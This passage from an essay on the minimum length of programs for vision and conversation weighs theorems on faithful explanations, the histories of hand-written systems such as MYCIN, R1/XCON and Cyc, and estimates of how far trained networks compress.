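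Even at the slowest rate, a person could read 10.9 million bits in a little over three weeks. We therefore can't use ImageNet's labels to show that image recognition needs a program too long to read, however generous our assumptions. At the same rate, a person could read 6.8 billion bits in forty working years. To prove that a program with 10% error must be that long, we would need a collection of at least 800 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

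Longer outputs could make a higher minimum length provable, because a caption of 100 characters has up to 130 bits of information, compared with 10 for a category label. But many different captions can suit the same photograph, and a program doesn't have to reproduce the one in the collection. The same is true of replies in a conversation. In control, several routes across a room may be equally good, so there is often no fixed list of correct actions to apply the formula to.

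### Suzuki and Wang's theorem

Suzuki and Wang's impossibility theorem, published in May 2026, relates the length of an explanation to the complexity of the outputs a system must produce. They call it the "Fundamental Quadrilemma" because it shows that four conditions can't all hold at once.

| Condition | How the theorem measures it |
|---|---|
| The environment is complex | The correct output has a high conditional complexity given the input, on average |
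| The system performs well | It gives the correct outputs a high probability, so its average surprise is low |
| People can interpret the explanation | The explanation is short, which is necessary but not sufficient |
| The explanation is completely faithful | A fixed program can use it to calculate the system's output probabilities to any precision |

The earlier version of the inequality was for a single input and output. Averaged over the environment, it becomes

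average surprise + average bits in the explanation ≥ average conditional complexity of the output

up to a constant and a small logarithmic term. If the right-hand side is large and the system performs well, the explanation has to be long. A faithful explanation of the whole system has to be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, apart from a constant.

For one photograph with one of 1,000 labels, the right-hand side is only about 10 bits, the length of the label. The constant that the theorem leaves out includes the lengths of several fixed programs, such as the one that turns explanations into probabilities, which surely total more than 10 bits. The theorem therefore rules out no explanation of a single label, not even an empty one. It can matter only for long outputs or large batches. If we treat all of ImageNet as one input and its 1.28 million labels as one output,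 the right-hand side could reach 12.8 million bits. The theorem then works much like the data bound, but with surprise in place of a list of corrections.

High complexity doesn't guarantee a long explanation, even when the outputs are long. If an environment produces a million new coin tosses each time, its outputs are very complex, but "every outcome is equally likely" is a short explanation that is faithful to the best possible system. The system's high surprise accounts for the complexity. If the environment instead produces the same patternless series of a million bits every time, a good system predicts it with certainty, so its surprise is zero and a faithful explanation has to contain the series. Suzuki and Wang use an example of this second kind to prove that their bound can exceed what ordinary entropy gives. Conversation has some of both, since a good system can predict many facts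 but not another person's exact choice of words.

The theorem also covers a network's internal states if we count them as part of its output. The output may then contain millions of numbers, and a faithful explanation might have to be very long. But a program written to replace the network doesn't need to have the same internal states.

In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang explain why they don't measure the complexity of the environment's complete rule. Suppose a simple rule for the probabilities of different outputs is changed so that one output is very slightly more likely and another very slightly less. If the first is a patternless string of a billion bits, an exact description of the new rule needs about a billion bits. The old rule is still short and predicts almost as well, and the difference in performance can be arbitrarily small. An exact program for a task can therefore be far longer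 than an almost perfect one.

Suzuki and Wang call it a "hypothesis" that natural environments are complex in the sense the theorem needs. They point out that nobody could generate text well enough until large language models arrived, which suggests that no short program does it. They add that calculation can't confirm this, and that if someone wrote a short program for the task, the quadrilemma would no longer be a problem. The theorem thus assumes step 1 of the argument instead of proving it. It also sets no limit on running time and covers only completely faithful explanations.

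### What tolerance does to the limits

As noted earlier, Shrisha Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* shows that an explanation with zero error can't be simpler than the model. This result guarantees only that a significantly simpler explanation differs from the model on at least one input.

A program that is allowed a few wrong answers may be much shorter than an exact one. Suppose that a function of fifty yes-or-no features answers "no" except on a million combinations chosen without any pattern. An exact program has to identify these combinations, which takes about 31 million bits. A one-line program that always answers "no" is wrong on fewer than one in a billion combinations. Almost any user would accept it if all combinations were equally common, but it is worthless if the million exceptions are the cases that matter. The tolerance for error therefore has to reflect which cases people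 meet and how serious each mistake is.

The paper proves that allowing more error can never increase the length an explanation needs. How much shorter the explanation can be depends on the function. For the one with a million exceptions, a tiny tolerance removes nearly all of the length. For a typical function of fifty features, a program that may be wrong a quarter of the time still needs about 18% of the full list of answers, or some 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The paper's method of proof supports this figure. Its stronger stated result, that almost the whole list is necessary, can't be right, because a program could store 60% of the answers, give the more common answer for the rest, and be wrong at most 20% of the time.

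The paper also concludes that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even for smooth functions, whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate. It divides the space of inputs into small boxes and stores one value for each. This shows that a table of that size is enough, but a much shorter program may exist. The paper's lower limit assumes that a program of k bits can return at most 2^(k+1) different values. That is false, because a one-line program that returns its input unchanged can return as many different values as it has inputs. The table can also be much smaller if real data occupy only a small part of the space. With ten boxes along each direction, data that vary in only ten directions need about 10¹⁰ boxes, while a full space of 1,000 directions needs 10^1,000.

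The paper concludes that no regulation can both allow unrestricted AI capabilities and require human-interpretable explanations with negligible error. The proof measures error by the worst case, so a single wrong answer on a yes-or-no task counts as the largest possible error. It doesn't rule out a readable explanation that is wrong once in a trillion cases. If a regulator limited the average error instead, the theorem leaves open whether readable explanations could meet that limit.

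### The missing definition of "cat"

All these results assume that the task is a function with one right answer for each input. Nobody has written down such a function for "this photograph contains a cat". People may disagree about whether a lynx, a bronze statue, a cartoon or a tail sticking out from behind a sofa counts. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove that a recogniser is correct or that every recogniser must be long.

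A definition would also settle much of the dispute about length. Suppose someone wrote a formal test that could decide whether a proposed answer was right for any photograph. A program could try "yes", then "no", and return whichever passed, so the shortest recogniser would be at most slightly longer than the test. If no short recogniser exists, there can't be a short definition of this kind either. This fits von Neumann's suggestion that the simplest definition of visual analogy might be the wiring of the brain. If someone found a short definition, step 1 would fail for cats, at least without a time limit.

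In practice, researchers use substitute definitions. They can treat human labels on a set of photographs as the definition and prove, by running a program, that the program agrees with 98% of the labels, but this proof covers only those photographs. They can also treat a trained network as the definition and try to prove that a shorter program always gives the same answers. The shorter program would then have to copy the network's mistakes, because they are correct under that definition.

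Some language tasks have formal definitions. A computer can check a sum or a proof in formal logic, but not whether a summary leaves out something important. In control, a video game's code and scoring rules define success exactly. If the game is finite and its code is short, a short program can play it perfectly by exhaustive search, as in chess, if running time doesn't matter. Success has no such definition for a household robot told to tidy the kitchen, because someone would first have to specify what counts as a cup, a stain or rubbish.

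## What hand-written expert, language, vision and game systems show

We can't determine mathematically whether vision or conversation needs a program too long to read, but people spent decades trying to write programs for both by hand. Many attempts failed, though only one of the likely causes has to do with program length. People who expect the programs to be long still count these failures as evidence.

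Hand-written systems may fall short because the tasks need too many rules. If so, accuracy should improve more and more slowly as a system grows, however much time and money go into it, and narrow tasks should be far easier than broad ones. Another possible reason is that finding, writing and updating the rules takes more labour than people can pay for. New rules would then keep helping for as long as someone paid for them, and the worst trouble would come where the subject changes quickly or experts can't put their knowledge into words. Or rules may be brittle, failing abruptly on cases their writers didn't foresee. If they are brittle however many there are, a system of five million rules should be about as fragile on such cases as a system of 500.

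### MYCIN

Expert systems are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. One of its rules identifies an organism as *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.6 out of 1, if it is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and gives a negative result on a standard stain. According to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the program grew to about 500 rules. At roughly 300 characters a rule, a person could read them all in under three hours.

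Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case received prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one author was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test shows that the program was about as good as a specialist but doesn't show that it was better.

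MYCIN never reached the hospital wards, and its team retired the knowledge base in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that a consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building, and that doctors preferred to phone a colleague. These reasons have little to do with the number of rules. The team also identifies getting knowledge out of experts as the critical bottleneck in building such systems, and says the main difficulties with larger sets of rules are constructing and maintaining them. This account directly supports the labour explanation, at least within a narrow subject.

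MYCIN was also brittle. The computer scientist John McCarthy told it that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. The team had given it a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, but nothing that connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy. One more rule would have fixed McCarthy's example, but handling every example of this kind would require a large share of what people know about bodies. For this reason, the team recommends the method only for problems with a small, closed vocabulary. MYCIN failed here because it lacked knowledge, so its brittleness is hard to separate from its length.

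MYCIN was short, but students found it hard to learn from. The team had assumed that rules good enough to treat patients would also be good enough for teaching. But a rule might go straight from a symptom to a conclusion, leaving out two or three steps of physiology in between. Students had trouble remembering such rules, and a version that included those steps would have been longer.

### R1 and the cost of keeping up

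Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that customers assembled from hundreds of optional parts. R1, later renamed XCON, checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University created it (a different McDermott complained about procedures called UNDERSTAND). His history of the project, *The Formative Years*, is unusually precise about where the rules came from.

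R1's demonstration version of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Five months later R1 had 750, and McDermott was surprised that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The long-tail argument predicts this pattern. In a formal test on 50 recent orders, R1 made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC put it to work. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five classes. Two of these, bad input and false alarms, weren't R1's fault, so the program's own knowledge was wrong or incomplete for roughly 24% of orders.

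The number of rules is a poor measure of how much knowledge R1 needed. When McDermott's group rewrote the program in 1980, it shrank from 750 rules to about 500 while gaining some abilities. The group cut about 150 rules by removing repetition, generalising and simplifying the strategy. By December the count had risen to 850, but only about 100 of the new rules added knowledge that problem reports had shown was missing. The other 250 covered new jobs, such as planning the floor layout of a computer room.

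R1 kept growing as it covered more machines. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) reports 2,500 rules a few years later, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports 6,200, about half of which changed every year. R1 still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language to make the work easier. Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

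These figures give an estimate of R1's long tail. Errors fell from about 24% of orders to about 3.5%, a factor of seven, while the number of rules grew by a factor of eight. In the long-tail formula, that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.9, at which halving the error takes slightly more than twice as many rules. At the exponent of 1.083 that Michaud and colleagues' theory gives for language, it takes about 4,200 times as many. The estimate is crude because the two error rates come from different kinds of record and the task widened between the two measurements. But R1 shows no sign of the steeply diminishing returns that the length explanation predicts.

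Its main difficulty was that its rules had to keep changing. If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, someone has to revise about 12 every working day. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T. They report that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, which suggests that the changes came from the products and not from the use of rules. Some of the constraints had no basis in engineering, because the marketing department had imposed them. These were arbitrary facts, like Lillicrap and Kording's facts about balloons, and a better theory of telephone equipment would not have predicted them.

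R1 was still short at its largest, when it had 6,200 rules. McDermott prints one rule in English, and it is about 600 characters long. If that is typical, the rules total 3.7 million characters, which a person could read in about a week and a half. The parts catalogue and the program that applied the rules would add to this. DEC struggled to maintain R1 even though it was far shorter than any reasonable limit on what a person could read.

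### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. A medical program that also contained everyday knowledge about men, women and birth would have rejected McCarthy's sample. Lenat thought these systems needed more knowledge, and that people would have to write most of it by hand before a program could learn the rest by reading.

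In a 1995 article, Lenat reported that Cyc had taken 100 person-years of work and contained about a million hand-written assertions of common sense. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc's company sold it for specialised uses, such as helping medical researchers search patient records. Lenat had hoped that during the 1990s Cyc would begin to extend its general knowledge mainly by reading, but it never reached that stage.

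Lenat defended the project until his death in 2023. In an article that year, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc, unlike language models, could justify an answer step by step from statements a person can inspect. They also proposed combining the two, so that Cyc could check a language model's output. This is a good defence of explicit knowledge as something people can audit, but it doesn't show that Cyc had enough of it.

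Cyc is the best available test of whether an open-ended subject needs too many rules, because it was far larger than other projects could fund. Its result fits all three explanations. Thirty million assertions may have been far too few. They may have been the wrong ones, since nobody can list what "everyone knows" by thinking about it. Or logic may be a poor format for common sense, which is full of exceptions. A graph of Cyc's accuracy on a fixed test as it grew from one million to 30 million assertions would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the company published few results on shared tests.

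Project Halo compared three such systems in 2003. The teams, one of them from Cyc's company, had four months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their programs then answered exam questions at about the level of a passing grade in the American Advanced Placement test. The organisers put the cost at around $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding a 1,000-page textbook, which a person can read in about 46 hours, would cost $10 million.

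### Weather bulletins, manuals and everything else

Translation gives the clearest comparison between narrow and broad tasks, because one group used similar methods on both. The TAUM group at the University of Montreal wrote METEO, which translated Canadian weather bulletins from English into French. It went into daily service in 1977, and its successors ran until 2001, by then translating tens of millions of words a year. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a clipped style with few verbs and almost no tenses. METEO also recognised sentences it couldn't analyse and passed them to a human translator, so an unforeseen sentence caused a short delay instead of a wrong forecast.

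The same group then tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals. The vocabulary was much larger, and the manuals were full of strings of nouns such as "fuel pump suction line", in which only someone who knows the machine can tell which words belong together. The translations were often usable, but correcting them cost too much for the system to compete with human translators, and the project ended in 1981. The system had succeeded on forecasts, and moving to manuals, which are still a specialised kind of text, was enough to make it fail. The length explanation predicts a gradient like this, but so does the labour explanation, since a larger dictionary takes more work to write.

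Google used rule-based software to translate unrestricted text in most of its languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system. The older software came from SYSTRAN, which had built up its dictionaries and rules over decades. Google's switch was attractive partly because it saved labour. Twenty languages make 380 directions of translation, and a statistical system can learn each one from existing translations, while a rule-based system needs linguists for every language and extra rules for many pairs. The switch shows that learning took less labour and, by then, usually gave better translations. It leaves open whether a readable set of rules could have matched the systems of 2007, which neural networks soon surpassed.

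Speech recognition went through the same change earlier. Linguists once hoped to define each speech sound by its physical properties, but Salo's *Information Processing and Algorithmic Complexity* lists five things that affect how a sound is pronounced, including stress, grammar and the movements needed for neighbouring sounds. In a five-year American research programme that ended in 1976, several teams tried to combine hand-written knowledge of this kind. The most successful system, Harpy, understood about 95% of test sentences with a vocabulary of around 1,000 words. It compiled its knowledge into a single network of possible pronunciations and searched for the best path, a method taken from an earlier statistical system.

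Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM took the statistical approach much further. For a recording A, their recogniser looks for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. A common way to estimate the second factor is to count how often each word follows the two before it. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 8 trillion possible triples. Most never occur, but the useful ones number in the millions, and no linguist could write down their frequencies from memory.

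MYCIN's experts didn't face this problem. The team found that four or five degrees of strength were enough for its rules, and that the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 hardly mattered. A doctor can supply that, since it takes little more than two bits per rule. A speech recogniser combines a great many weak clues, and people have no conscious access to their weights, so hiring more experts to write them down wouldn't help. But the tables of counts were also much longer than any expert system, so speech gives some support to the length explanation as well. Not all of that length had to come from data, since recognisers kept using pronunciation dictionaries written largely by people, some with more than 100,000 entries.

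### Hand-designed features in vision

People are even less able to say how they see. Before 2012, the best systems for recognising objects in photographs used features that researchers had designed. The best known, David Lowe's SIFT, divides a patch of the image into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. A page or two of code can calculate them.

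In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a program could make five guesses at the category of each photograph. AlexNet, a network that learned its features from the photographs, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best entry based on hand-designed features. Researchers abandoned hand-designed features within a few years.

Neither entry was a hand-written program, though the result is often cited as proof that hand-written vision failed. The older systems fed hand-written features into a trained classifier. A leading one from the previous two years had well over 100 million trained weights, while AlexNet had about 60 million. The hand-written part of the older systems was short and readable, but most of their length was in the learned part, so the competition compared two long programs, and the one with fewer weights won. The result is good evidence that training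 finds better features than people do, but it is little help in judging how long a vision program has to be.

A much shorter program had already handled a narrower visual task. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a detector that found upright, forward-facing faces in real time on an ordinary computer. It compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, using patterns such as the eyes being darker than the cheeks, and rejects most of the image after a few comparisons. The detector used 6,061 of these comparisons, which a learning algorithm had picked from about 180,000 candidates. Identifying one candidate takes about 18 bits. If its threshold and weight take another 32, the whole list comes to some 300,000 bits, which a person could read in under four hours at the slowest rate in the earlier table. Most of the entries would mean little to the reader, and the detector worked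 poorly on faces in profile. As with translation, there was a short program for the restricted case but nothing comparable for the general one.

### Games

Hand-written programs have sometimes beaten learned ones. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, a new map every time, and rules that interact in obscure ways. In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, entrants could submit either hand-written code or trained networks. Hand-written code won by a large margin, according to the organisers' report, although no program came close to finishing the game. The winner, AutoAscend, follows explicit strategies for fighting, exploring and finding food.

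Two years later, Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus trained networks to imitate AutoAscend from records of its games. Larger networks did better, but size alone didn't close the gap with AutoAscend. On this task, the hand-written program was shorter than the networks and played better. NetHack is unusually well suited to hand-written programs, because its source code is public and its players have spent decades writing down what they know. Most of the work of finding the rules was therefore done before the competition began.

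The chess program Stockfish was far stronger than any human player while it still judged positions with an evaluation written by volunteers, which covered such things as pawn structure and the safety of the king. The volunteers put a lot of work into it, testing each proposed change in thousands of automatic games, and the computer also tuned many of the numbers. In 2020, they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, which raised the program's rating by around 80 to 100 points in their tests. A player with an 80-point advantage scores about 61% of the available points. The old evaluation stayed in the code until 2023, when the developers deleted it because it no longer made the program stronger.

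Stockfish's deleted hand-written evaluation was about 3,000 lines long. At 40 characters a line and 7 bits a character, that is 0.84 million bits. Its first network had about 10.5 million weights, or 168 million bits at 16 bits a weight, so it was about 200 times as long. The network improved Stockfish's play about as much as one or two doublings of its thinking time would. A similar trade-off between length and thinking time appears in Shannon's two earlier designs for a chess player, one that searches and one that looks up the answer.

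Stockfish is the closest case to a controlled experiment, since the rest of the program stayed much the same and a shortage of people willing to write the code can't explain the result. It supports a modest version of the length explanation, in which a few thousand readable lines contain most of what is worth knowing and a longer program contains somewhat more. But nobody has shown that the improvement needed 168 million bits.

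### Too little information or faulty design

Salo draws the stronger conclusion from the history of AI that models of the mind fail to scale up because they contain too little total information, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, not because their designs are wrong. Symbolic programs rely on recursion, which reuses the same few lines. A neural network repeats one simple unit many times and sets the connections with a pseudorandom generator, so it is less complex than it looks. Both camps hoped that complexity would emerge from simple principles. Salo argues that it can't, and that a program without enough information would need an impossible amount of computation to compensate.

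He illustrates this with Martians who watch human chess games without knowing how people think. They could find a short rule that picks good moves, but it would rely on searching huge numbers of positions. People look at perhaps 50 positions, so they must draw on a large store of knowledge.

Builders of expert systems knew this trade-off well. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) contrasts "high-road" systems, which reason in very small steps and were too slow for large practical problems, with "middle-road" systems, which mostly apply ready-made tactics supplied by experts. R1 was an extreme case. It took about 1,000 steps to configure a typical order, with an average of three possible paths at each step, or about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible routes. McDermott had expected R1 to generate possibilities and test them, but with enough rules it could select the right step each time without backtracking.

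Salo's claim has held up well in one respect. He said that someone could put the missing information into a network's weights or a large databank, but that nobody had. People have since put it into weights on a very large scale, and the resulting networks can see and converse. The databank approach, used in Cyc, didn't produce the same result, so the amount of information can't be the whole explanation. It also matters which information a program has and whether the program can use it quickly.

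Design mattered in the smaller systems too. McDermott's rewrite removed a third of R1's rules, so part of its length had come from poor design. At AT&T, Wright and colleagues kept all the facts about a product in one place, in a language that automatically detected many contradictions. With a little help, product experts could read and correct the entries. The developers found the knowledge straightforward to maintain, even though AT&T's products changed about as fast as DEC's.

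Salo's argument that no simple algorithm can recognise a speech sound also has a gap. It relies on researchers having found no simple physical property shared by every instance of the sound, but failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists. Chess, his own example, can be solved by a short but slow program. His claim is more plausible if the program must also run within a time limit. Even then, he would need a reason to think the failed programs were near the limit of what people could read, and almost none were.

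### How long a program people could afford to write

The table shows estimated times for reading the rules or assertions in four hand-written systems at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume. The estimate for Cyc uses 60 characters per assertion, and the others use the lengths given above.

| System | Hand-written content | Characters | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's old evaluation | 3,000 lines | 0.12 million | 2 hours |
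| MYCIN | 500 rules | 0.15 million | 2 hours |
| R1/XCON in 1987 | 6,200 rules | 3.7 million | 57 hours |
| Cyc | 30 million assertions | 1,800 million | 14 working years |

Apart from Cyc, these programs are far shorter than what one person could read, because people write much more slowly than they read. R1 reached 750 rules, or about 450,000 characters, after slightly less than one person-year of work. A person could read 131 million characters in the same time, almost 300 times as much.

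When the subject keeps changing, upkeep puts a ceiling on length. If each of n people can write w rules a year, and a share s of the rules needs replacing every year, the largest program they can sustain is

n × w / s

With w at 750 and s at one half, each person can maintain 1,500 rules. A hundred people working full-time could maintain 150,000 rules, or 90 million characters, which one person could read in about eight months. The practical limit would be lower, because w falls as a program becomes harder to change, and Soloway reports that XCON was becoming harder to change.

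The successes are stronger evidence about program length than the failures are. MYCIN and METEO prove that short, readable programs can do some narrow tasks as accurately as those systems did. The failures on open-ended tasks make it unlikely that a few thousand rules of the kind specialists can dictate would be enough for conversation or general vision, but they are only weak evidence against programs a thousand times longer.

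Over a forty-year career, a person could read about 5.2 billion characters. Writing that much would take nearly 12,000 person-years at the rate R1 was written, or about 6,000 at the rate Cyc was. Cyc reached about a third of that length, and nobody attempted anything similar for vision. Until AI agents began to write and maintain code cheaply, most programs short enough for a patient person to read were too expensive to write.

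## How far trained networks can be compressed

Long programs for vision or conversation were impractical to write by hand, but training produces them easily. As the chess programs showed, a trained network's size is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that performs as well, and that program can be far shorter. AlexNet's 60 million weights take about 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each, or eleven working years of reading at the slowest rate, and much smaller networks now recognise photographs better. Researchers can lower the limit in several ways, but the resulting figures don't all measure the same thing.

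### Pruning and quantization

Pruning deletes the weights that matter least and usually retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values, so it takes fewer bits to store. In *Deep Compression* (2015), Song Han, Huizi Mao and William Dally applied both to AlexNet. They removed about nine-tenths of the weights, rounded the others to at most 256 shared values, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. The file shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9 megabytes, or 55 million bits, with no loss of accuracy. A person could read that many bits in about four months.

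For large language models, the best quantization methods reach 4 bits a weight or fewer with little loss, according to Qiu and colleagues. They also explain why neither pruning nor quantization can find a network's shortest description. A network with billions of weights trained on only a few examples has a short description, because the training code, the random seed and those examples are enough to reproduce every weight. But few of its weights will be close to zero, so pruning can't remove many of them, and quantization can't store a weight in less than one bit. The compressed file therefore grows with the number of weights, even if the network has learned almost nothing.

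### Training along random directions

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) instead restricted what training could change. It illustrates the idea with a list of 1,000 numbers in ten groups of 100, where the first group has to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. The list has to meet only ten conditions, so ten adjustable quantities are enough, and the problem's *intrinsic dimension* is ten.

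For a network, they fixed a random starting point and d random directions, and let training choose only how far to move along each direction:

weights = random starting weights + random directions × d trained numbers

A short program can regenerate the starting point and the directions from a seed, so that program and the d numbers are enough to describe the network. Li and colleagues increased d until the network reached 90% of the performance that ordinary training achieves. Their handwritten digits come from MNIST, a standard collection, and their small photographs from CIFAR-10, the ten-category collection that Shuvaev and colleagues also used. The table gives their results, with lengths calculated at 32 bits per number.

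| Task | Weights in the network | Trained numbers needed | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 199,210 | 750 | 24,000 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 44,426 | 290 | 9,280 |
| Small photographs, convolutional network | 62,006 | 2,900 | 92,800 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 16 million |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 562 | 4 | 128 |
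| Making a simulated humanoid walk | 166,673 | 700 | 22,400 |
| The video game Pong, from the screen image | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 192,000 |

The intrinsic dimension depends much less on the size of the network than the size of a compressed file does. Across twenty fully connected networks for recognising digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension by only 1.33. The design of the network matters more. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, which suits pictures because neighbouring pixels are related. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, the convolutional network needed 1,400 numbers instead of 290, while the fully connected one needed 750 either way. On the unscrambled digits, the few lines of code that describe the filters had therefore replaced more than a thousand trained numbers.

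A larger network needed 190,000 numbers to memorise random labels for the digits, or 3.8 numbers per label. The method can therefore be used to distinguish a task that follows a rule from one with arbitrary labels.

The control tasks have short descriptions, but they are narrow, and none resembles running a household. Playing Pong takes over eight times as many numbers as walking, perhaps because the Pong player has to interpret an image while the humanoid receives measurements of its own body. The 90% threshold also makes every task look easier. When Li and colleagues required performance as good as ordinary training achieves, the results varied widely, and matching a very well-tuned network could take nearly as many numbers as it had weights. If the long-tail argument is right, the last few per cent of performance should require many more numbers, although careful tuning of the original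 network could have the same effect.

### Sending labels instead of weights

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used a method that never writes down the weights at all. It is the scheme behind Finzi and colleagues' loss-curve estimates, in which a sender and a receiver keep identical networks by training on each batch of data after it arrives. Here the sender, Alice, has a collection of images with their labels, and the receiver, Bob, already has the images, so Alice sends only the labels. A label to which the network gives probability p takes

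log₂(1/p) bits

so a label with a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits and one with a probability of 10% takes 3.3. The method's name, *prequential coding*, combines "predictive" and "sequential".

The table compares it with sending the weights. The figures for weights are minimums, because Alice would also have to correct the network's mistakes.

| What Alice sends | MNIST, kilobits | Accuracy on new digits | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Accuracy on new photographs |
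|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, without a network | 199 | – | 166 | – |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Labels, with retraining after each batch | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

In 2018 these results helped settle whether networks with millions of weights could compress their data at all. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) shortened the codes "by large margins", mainly by continuing to train one network while replaying old examples.

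The 4.10-kilobit MNIST code, about 512 bytes, can't read digits on its own. Bob also needs the 60,000 training images, which take 376 million bits uncompressed, and the code that trains the network. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests counting that code as the length of its Python source plus every library it needs to run. A self-contained digit reader built from all this would be far longer than the network it reproduces. The 4.10 kilobits are therefore an upper bound on the conditional complexity of the labels, given the images and the learning method.

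That still tells us something about minimum lengths. A collection's labels can't force a program to be longer than their own conditional complexity. For MNIST, this is at most 4,100 bits plus the length of the learning code, and for CIFAR-10 at most 45,300 bits plus the code. If either task needs a long program, the labels in these collections can't prove it. (The much higher ceiling for ImageNet assumed labels with no pattern at all.)

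The length of a prequential code also depends on how quickly a network learns, so it can overstate the length of a simple rule. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three digits in red, green and blue and labelled each image with only the red digit. After 100,000 examples, networks that received all three colours did about as well on new images as networks that received only red. But the codes for the three-colour networks were about 430 bits longer, because those networks needed more examples to learn to ignore green and blue.

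Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use these code lengths to predict which rule a network will learn. They assume that, given N examples, training favours the rule with the smallest total of

length of the rule + N × bits needed per label

A longer rule is therefore worth using only when it saves more bits on the labels than it adds in length. If it takes 10,000 more bits than a simple rule and saves 0.1 bits per label, training should switch to it at about 100,000 examples. One test of this prediction used digits whose colour usually, but not always, indicated the right answer. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. In a second test, the images also carried small watermarks that indicated the answer, but only to a network that had memorised many patterns. With enough data, networks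 switched from shape to the watermarks. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The shortest program for a collection of images may rely on a shortcut that fails when the colours change, and a longer program may be a list of watermarks. The compressed length therefore applies only to images like those in the collection.

### Short descriptions and errors on new cases

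A short description limits how much worse a network can do on new cases than on its training examples. If a network takes L bits to describe and trained on n independent examples, then with 95% confidence

error on new cases ≤ error on training examples + √((0.69 × L + 3) / 2n)

This gives an upper limit on a program's average error, even to someone who can't read the program, but the description must be very short for the limit to be useful. At 8.6 million bits, the formula doesn't rule out a digit reader being wrong every time.

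*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first meaningful guarantee of this kind for ImageNet, from a network compressed to 358 kilobytes. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) combined random directions with quantization and got much smaller files. Its best guarantee for MNIST came from a file of 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. The formula above would add 13 percentage points to the network's training error, while a tighter version gave a bound of 11.6% with the training error included.

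Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network for ImageNet into a file of 46.3 kilobytes, or about 370,000 bits, which a person could read in under five hours. But they could guarantee only that its error rate would be no more than about 94%. About 32 percentage points of that figure come from the file's length, so the compressed network was probably wrong on more than half of its training photographs. They chose the file size that gave the best guarantee, which isn't the size needed for good recognition.

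*Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) makes a similar objection. Modern networks often have almost no training error, so a guarantee based on a compressed substitute for the network that makes many errors may mostly reflect the compression scheme. The complexity term in the method of Lotfi and colleagues also barely changed as the training set grew, although more data should change how well a network generalises.

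Prequential codes respond better to such differences. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* compares 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each one, it takes the length of the prequential code and subtracts the number of bits needed to send the same labels with the finished network. The result correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training error and error on new photographs, so networks with higher values tended to generalise worse.

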